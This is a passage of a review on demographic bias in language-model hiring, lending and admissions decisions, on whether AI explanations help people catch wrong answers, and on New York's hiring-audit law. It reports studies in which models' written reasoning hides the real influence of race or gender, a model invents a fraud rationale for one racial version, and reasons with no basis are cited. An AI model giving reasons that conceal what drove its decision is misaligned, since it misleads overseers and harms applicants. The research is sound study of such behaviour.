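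The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, while keeping the anti-bias instructions. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no gap, now had gaps of 6–9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and gaps under single instructions reached 15 points. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

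In those tests the models answered only yes or no. When they had to reason in writing first, the details about Meta no longer produced a measurable gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer that tested its system before adding this rule would have good evidence of fairness only for the earlier prompt.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10–11% more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged this. The hint tests had suggested that a model's reasoning may omit an influence as simple as a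 name.

The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, and details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. So that language, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, doesn't seem to be the main reason that a few details about a company matter so much. Another possible explanation is that developers have trained their models to be fair on prompts like the standard tests, and that this training carries over imperfectly to other prompts. Karvonen and Marks didn't test this.

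Part of the reason may be that a bias test can miss a model's preference when nearly every candidate passes or nearly every candidate fails. Suppose a model's scores for candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a certain kind of name adds 2 points. If the pass mark is 35, 99.7% of candidates with those names pass, compared with 99.4% of the others. If it is 60, 58% and 50% pass. The model's preference is the same in both cases, but a test with the lower pass mark would almost certainly miss it. A very high pass mark hides a preference just as well. Under the top 10% rule, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

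The study's prompts still typically lacked the detailed job description that most real ones include. Without one, a model may give more weight to the other information in the prompt. The study also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Since instructions in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations. Their method has four steps:

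1. Run the model on short, artificial descriptions of decisions about people, and calculate the average activation at each layer for Black applicants and for White ones.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction, *u*, that is associated with race.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
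4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint:

new activation = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose the White average lies at −1 along *u* and the Black average at 3, so *b* is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves down by 1.6 and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end up at 1, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two applicants. The activations don't change in other directions. The researchers did this for race and gender, in every layer and at every position in the text.

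In the four edited open-weight models, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés signalled race through a college instead of a name. Without the edit, models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An employer can use the edit if it closes the gap in interview rates, even if it doesn't show how the models represent race.

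The edit lowered two of the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point, but Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. A cruder version that set the race and gender components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method also removes only the attributes someone has chosen in advance, so an edit for race and gender could leave a religious bias in place.

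### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan applications with different religious affiliations appeared at the start, automated the search for such attributes. They looked for unverbalized biases in seven models as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model, which proposes attributes that might affect decisions. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test.
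3. For each attribute, have a language model rewrite applications in two versions, one with the attribute and one without it. Another model discards attributes whose two versions differ in other ways.
4. Run the model under test on the original applications, and drop any attribute it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
5. Run it on 200 pairs and find those in which the two versions get different decisions. If the attribute has no effect, about half of these pairs should favour each version.
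6. Drop the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions, or if it has almost no chance of reaching statistical significance.
7. Repeat with more pairs until the evidence is strong enough or the applications run out.

A search like this produces false alarms unless it corrects for the number of attributes tested. At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 100 attributes that have no effect would yield about five apparent biases. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of attributes they tested, so a test of 100 attributes would use a threshold of 0.05% for each.

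The search found these unverbalized biases, with the largest gap in acceptance rates in each case:

| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336 résumés) | Favoured women in five models, by up to 5.1 points | Favoured Black candidates in five models, by up to 5.1 points | Favoured Spanish speakers in one model, by 4.0 points |
| Loans (2,500 applications) | Favoured women in five models, by up to 2.8 points | Favoured ethnic minorities in two models, by up to 6.0 points, and minority religions in one, by 3.7 points | Favoured proficient English in three models, by up to 4.8 points, and formal writing in two, by up to 4.4 points |
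| University admissions (1,500 applications) | Favoured women in three models, by up to 6.0 points | Favoured minorities in four models, by up to 5.8 points | None |

One application came from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was exceptionally high for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved him. Either response alone would look like competent underwriting to a loan officer. Across 1,490 such pairs, the model approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

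The preference for Spanish speakers might be a preference for people who speak several languages. To check, the researchers gave four other models résumés that mentioned fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5–5 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that part of the preference concerns ethnicity. Each test used only 200 pairs, and no language passed the full search.

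The method looks for influences that models don't mention, so it leaves out large ones that they do. Proficient English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the search excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unverbalized biases than most of the models, partly because it often discussed applicants' race openly. Discussing race openly makes its decisions easier to question but doesn't make them fairer.

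To see how many biases the search would miss, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and hide the reason. The search caught 34 of 40 such biases. It also correctly left out all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly. However, the researchers had told the model to always approve or reject based on the hidden attribute, so the hidden biases should have been easier to catch than a gap of 3 points.

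The search can find only attributes that the proposing model proposes. The rewritten applications can also contain odd combinations, such as a Spanish-sounding name with a Hindu affiliation, even though the quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because about a third of the 52 reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, although all of them passed the stricter test on pairs. All the résumés were for software engineering jobs, and the loan and admissions applications were synthetic.

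### Equal decisions with unequal reasons

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they made a second version set in a mostly White area with a similar average income in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Four small open-weight models then approved or denied both versions and chose reasons for each denial from the nine standard codes that lenders report to the government.

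Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, in Hispanic areas of New York, where it denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of their White-area versions, a difference of 20.6 points using unrounded rates. The impact ratio, which is the approval rate for the original applications divided by the rate for the White-area versions, was 0.69, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

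Mistral-7B would have passed that test easily. It denied both versions at nearly the same rate. Its largest significant gap was in Illinois, where it denied 49.8% of the Black-area versions and 47.5% of the White-area ones, an impact ratio of 0.96. But it gave different reasons for its denials. When it denied both versions of an application in the New York Hispanic-area test, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-area version and 2.56 for the White-area one. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of these Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones.

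The reason for a denial matters almost as much as the decision to someone who wants to apply again. An applicant who is told their debts are too high can pay some off, or dispute the figure if it is wrong, but an applicant who is told only "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. US credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues consider an unexplained "Other" close to a violation.

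Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. In the comparison of Black and White areas in Georgia, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, gave credit history as a reason in 52.6% of the Black-area versions and 45.9% of the White-area ones. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model had no basis for this reason in either version. In the comparison of Hispanic and White areas in New York, Llama-3.1-8B gave inadequate collateral as a reason in 39.7% of the Hispanic-area versions and 25.4% of the White-area ones, although the loan was the same share of the home's value in both.

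Anti-bias instructions had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. That general instruction also made the use of the vague reason "Other" more unequal. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two versions separately for each model, state and minority group, for a total of 60 comparisons. "Other" was significantly more common for the minority-area version in 20 comparisons without an instruction and in 35 with the general fairness instruction.

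These results may overstate what a lender would see in practice. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, which a careful lender would leave out. It didn't include a credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The chat format also differed from the one the models were trained on, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions. The two areas' average incomes differed slightly, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

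### A racial signal that matters only when amplified

A model's decisions and reasons can both look fair while the model still carries information about race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with Black- or White-associated names. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The test would probably have detected a real gap of even one percentage point.

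They then calculated the average difference between the activations for Black and White names at each layer, and added a multiple of it to the activations for individual applicants:

new activation = *h* + α × (average for Black names − average for White names)

They applied this to 32 approved applicants with White names. In some of the middle layers, with α at 40, almost all the approvals turned into denials. Applying it in reverse to denied applicants with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was instead strongest for applicants with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving coherent answers under the same treatment, so it showed no reliable effect.

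As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with the average difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the effect isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar names. But the same-race differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same α produced a smaller change. A random change as large as the racial one would have been a better control.

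Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, would count an influence as bias even if it appears only when researchers intervene. They study models that refuse questions about which group is better or worse at something. Bias tests often score a refusal as fair, but when the researchers edited activations to make refusals less common, the answers revealed unfair preferences. On this view, training has hidden a model's preferences without removing them, and something other than those edits might also expose them. The researchers amplified the model's willingness to answer rather than the influence of race, so it is harder to argue that they created the preferences.

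Gemma-3-12B was arguably not biased, because it approved both groups at the same rate, and Arcuschin and colleagues count something as an unverbalized bias only if changing the input shifts decisions. The difference between the model's activations for the two racial groups was only about 1% as large as a typical activation, so multiplying it by 40 may have put the network in a state that no real application would produce. Many models could be made to discriminate by changing their internal numbers enough, just as someone could rewrite a fair computer program to discriminate.

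The second answer is right about the decisions Gemma-3-12B made in the test, but it gives a lender little comfort if an ordinary prompt can have a similar effect. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without asking for discrimination. The best prompts from four searches gave these results on new applications:

| What the prompt told the model to favour | Approved, White names | Approved, Black names |
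|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose name and region suggest social credibility | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Applicants whose name and location fit the area's successful homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Applicants with the professional background of the bank's most stable borrowers | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Applicants who look like typical reliable borrowers | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The first two prompts explicitly told the model to consider names, so it is less surprising that it did. The third didn't, and a bank could conceivably write something like it with no thought of race, yet it halved the approval rate for Black names relative to White ones. Equal approvals under one prompt are therefore weak evidence of equal approvals under another. Because the search targeted harmful prompts, it doesn't show how often a bank would write one by accident. It also doesn't show that the prompts work through the same internal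 signal that the researchers amplified.

### Why the direction of bias differs

Most of the hiring gaps above favour women and minorities, but Agarwal and colleagues found mortgage gaps that disadvantage minority areas. Model age explains some of the disagreement in this field. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names or men. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender.

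Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training intended to prevent discrimination against disadvantaged groups may have overcorrected, but they didn't test this. Gao and colleagues' results fit that idea, although only one of the models they tested dates from before 2024. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

Overcorrection can't be the whole story, because researchers have found different results for the same model:

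| Test of Llama-3.1-8B | What differed within each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews (Gao and colleagues) | Applicant's name | Favoured Black names by 3.0 points |
| Mortgages (Tripathy and Buckmann) | Applicant's name | Similar approval rates |
| Mortgages (Agarwal and colleagues) | Neighbourhood, including its minority share | Denied minority areas more often, by 12.0 points on average |

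The prompts also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the cause. Safety training may have taught models to be careful about a person's race but not about proxies such as neighbourhood statistics.

The direction of the bias can also depend on which output researchers measure. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for men. So a model could interview women more often and still suggest paying them less. Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used descriptions such as "technical" and the female ones "understanding". When the researchers kept these descriptions identical in a follow-up with four of the models,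 a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered wording in the job description may matter as well.

### What a single score leaves out

A bias benchmark score therefore describes how a model behaves with the particular prompts, identity signals and outputs tested. Llama-3.1-8B's results in hiring might reassure a lender worried about discrimination against minorities, but the same model denied mortgages more often in minority areas.

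Adding more tests and averaging them into one score can hide discrimination. If a model favours Black applicants by 5 points in hiring and White applicants by 5 points in lending, its average gap is zero, although it discriminates in both. Averaging the sizes of the gaps without their direction would give 5 points, which reveals a problem but not who is affected or in which decisions. Mistral-7B would score as nearly fair on a benchmark that records only approvals and denials, because the score leaves out the reasons the model gives rejected applicants.

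## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Organisations often rely on a person to catch mistakes that model testing missed. The lender's loan officer sees each recommendation and the model's reasoning, and can overrule it. This works only if she overrules wrong recommendations more often than right ones. An explanation could help her do that by exposing a mistake, but it could also make her more willing to agree.

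### More agreement or better judgement

These two effects are easy to confuse because both can raise accuracy. Suppose that without explanations the officer accepts 80% of the model's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, and that with explanations she accepts 90% and 70%. She agrees more often but is no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, then

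accuracy = *p* × (share of right ones accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − share of wrong ones accepted)

With a model that is right 80% of the time, explanations raise her accuracy from 72% to 78%. With a model that is right half the time, her accuracy stays at 60%. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, adding *d* to both acceptance rates changes her accuracy by *d*(2*p* − 1), which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time.

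Much of the early evidence for explanations has this weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In each one, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would probably have raised their accuracy.

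Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the law school questions.

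On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence score didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to be wary of the AI.

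### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of text that language models now show their users. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation of a science problem but would rarely be able to solve one from an elite Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight of these exam problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

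There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer, and the second also saw R1's full chain of thought. The third saw a summary of the chain of thought, the fourth a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Wrong answers as a share of those accepted |
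|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which they acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. Their figures don't support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. The full chain of thought left that rate unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers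 by almost 15 points.

Both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only version that did so.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. If the two-sided explanation made no difference, a gap of 7 points or more in wrong answers accepted would still arise about 31% of the time. For the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations, the figure is about 12%. The rise in right answers accepted with the full chain of thought is better supported, at about 3%, but one such result isn't surprising among so many possible comparisons. These calculations also treat every judgement as independent, although each person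 made several, so the true percentages are probably higher.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explanations mislead people, and somewhat better evidence that they help a little. Even with the two-sided explanation, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanation and the full chain of thought were equally good at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. With either one, people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The two-sided explanation just made people more cautious. They accepted about 7 fewer of every 100 answers than with the full chain of thought, whether the answers were right or wrong.

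Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, so people rejected about one extra right answer for each extra wrong answer they caught. If people rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would reject about nine extra right answers for each extra wrong one they caught. That might still be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but not for a spelling correction.

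The case against an answer may not contain much information either. In the example Palod and colleagues give, R1 has solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer list mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve the result. The model that wrote these arguments had instructions to argue both sides whether or not the answer was correct. A reader who can't do the calculation has to guess whether R1 made any of those mistakes.

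Bansal and colleagues also tried two-sided explanations, which highlighted the words that favoured each label or gave arguments for the two most likely answers. These were no better than one-sided explanations on any of the three tasks. The researchers then explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and both options when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

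Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless recommend a similar approach, in which a model gives the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. This might work better with doctors than with Palod's participants, because doctors know enough to weigh the arguments, but the existing experiments don't show whether it does.

### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied how people use an explanation when they can also look up the facts (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

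| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both. On average, participants rated the AI's justification about equally good whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

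Links alone helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Participants opened a link only about 28% of the time, but the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so those who did could find out when an answer was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of this benefit, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and people accepted those answers less often. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradictions occurred naturally in the AI's text, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, readers can detect a contradiction without knowing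 the subject.

### Doctors and patients

Knowing the subject doesn't always help professionals spot a faulty model. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. An ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with image-based explanations.

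A deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance, although the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see evidence of the fault, but most of the loss of accuracy remained. By contrast, Ribeiro's graduate students used a similar explanation to discover that a classifier relied on snow, but they had studied machine learning and had been asked to assess the classifier.

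Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the public with doctors. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at twelve photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the twelve. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

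| Shown with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result, but mainly because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. These effects balance when 4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of predictions that are right. With these effects, a written explanation would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Even with a much better AI, patients who receive a wrong prediction are worse off with the explanation.

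The explanations seldom contained made-up details. In one case, the AI had mistaken a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise mattered, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

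Doctors were also susceptible. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's prediction before they made their own diagnosis and others afterwards, then measured the share who were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors who saw written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. But the order made no significant difference to the doctors' overall final accuracy.

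People who followed the AI in this way also tended to be less accurate without it. Among the public, they had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu said that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

Explanations have had better results with specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with an AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations similar to clinicians' own significantly raised their trust and confidence, but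 not their accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the dermatologists in the later study got better at spotting the AI's mistakes or, if the AI was usually right, improved by agreeing with it more often.

### Why explanations persuade people

Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade because they are easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar photographs, but a paragraph connects what they see to a conclusion for them. It may also change what they see, since someone who has just read about an irregular border will look for one. The results fit this account, but the written explanations also named specific medical signs, so their content may have mattered more than their fluency. To separate the two, researchers have to vary how confident a text sounds independently of whether its reasoning is correct, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025)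 does.

Palod and colleagues speculate that people find a chain of thought persuasive because it resembles an expert's working. When participants said the chain of thought had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they said it hadn't. They were also less accurate when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). But people may call a text helpful once they have decided to believe it, so these results don't show that the resemblance caused the trust.

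Participants said the chain of thought helped them understand how R1 reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any kind of explanation. The one-sided explanation had the highest figure, 83.0%, although a different model wrote it afterwards without using R1's reasoning.

Another possible cause is that checking takes effort. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's help and analysed 409 of the replies. Only 17 people mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 had used it to read faster. Checking was rarest on the law school questions, perhaps because those arguments took longest to verify. The researchers didn't test this by varying how easy the same explanation was to check. Kim's study of links comes closest to such a test. The links made checking easier and people accepted fewer wrong answers, but links can also affect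 trust without anyone opening them.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer a broader account in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. Text that sets out steps, reconsiders them and reaches a conclusion makes a system look as if it thinks. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, because other people think too, and most lack the expertise to advise on, say, a drug dose. People must also believe that the system knows better. Lack and colleagues argue that AI gets this authority from machines' old reputation for objectivity and the newer impression that they understand language as people do. Users may then stop weighing the evidence and accept the system's judgement over their own. They may also assume that a system that does one task well can do related ones.

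Lack and colleagues cite a study in paediatric care in which an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". But their own paper is an argument without an experiment, and they say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Palod's experiment supports that caution, since seeing the full chain of thought didn't make people accept more wrong answers. It gives less support to Lack and colleagues' recommendation that users should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons.

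### When the reader can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) accounts for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the answer. If an AI says that 391 is not a prime number and explains that it equals 17 × 23, one multiplication confirms the answer, even if the AI reached it some other way. But the paper argues that most decisions can't be easily verified, whatever the explanation.

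When an explanation attributes a loan decision to the applicant's debts, the loan officer can check the debt ratio, but not whether the applicant will default or whether the debts led to the decision. The part she can check is correct, which may make her more confident about the parts she can't.

Fok's account fits the benefit of links and contradictions in Kim's experiment, and it could explain why dermatologists gained from explanations they could compare with the image. It fits some of Palod's results less well. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged R1's answer correctly 46.7% of the time if they saw only the answer and 58.9% if they also saw the full chain of thought. They presumably couldn't verify the solution, but they may have noticed signs of trouble, such as confusion or repeated reversals, which a summary can remove. Among participants who thought they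 might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 61.7% with the full chain of thought and 51.8% with the summary. These subgroups are small, so the differences are uncertain.

People can also learn when to trust a system by finding out whether it was right. Bansal's participants got the correct answer after every review, and one stopped taking the AI's advice after two mistakes. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take, whose owner soon learns to ignore the estimate. This learning is harder when feedback is slow, as it can be for a loan officer, who may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

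## What does a passed audit prove?

An auditor can examine thousands of decisions and publish the results, whereas a loan officer sees one case at a time. In New York City, for example, Local Law 144 has required yearly independent audits of hiring software since July 2023. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool ten business days before using it.

Complying with the law shows that a tool was audited, but not that it did well. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law doesn't require employers to take any particular action, whatever the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though other laws against discrimination would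 still apply.

### What New York's audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first sixteen months, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which they used.

The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so if the groups are large enough, the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is, and a good result is no evidence that the tool is fair.

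Real records can mislead too, because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose an employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.4. If the auditor adds 9,000 records from other employers, also split evenly between men and women, where the tool selected half of each group, the women's rate rises to 47% and the published ratio is 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

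For tools that give each applicant a score, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a different cut-off. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with an average of 60 and standard deviations of 10 and 8, half of each group scores above the median of 60, so the impact ratio is 1.0. An employer that interviews only applicants scoring above 80 would select 2.3% of the first group and 0.6% of the second, a ratio of 0.27.

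In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. An audit that compares many small groups will often find a low ratio by chance, so this doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. But it is hard to reconcile with how some companies described their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

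### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The impact ratios leave these people out, and the city doesn't let auditors infer the missing details.

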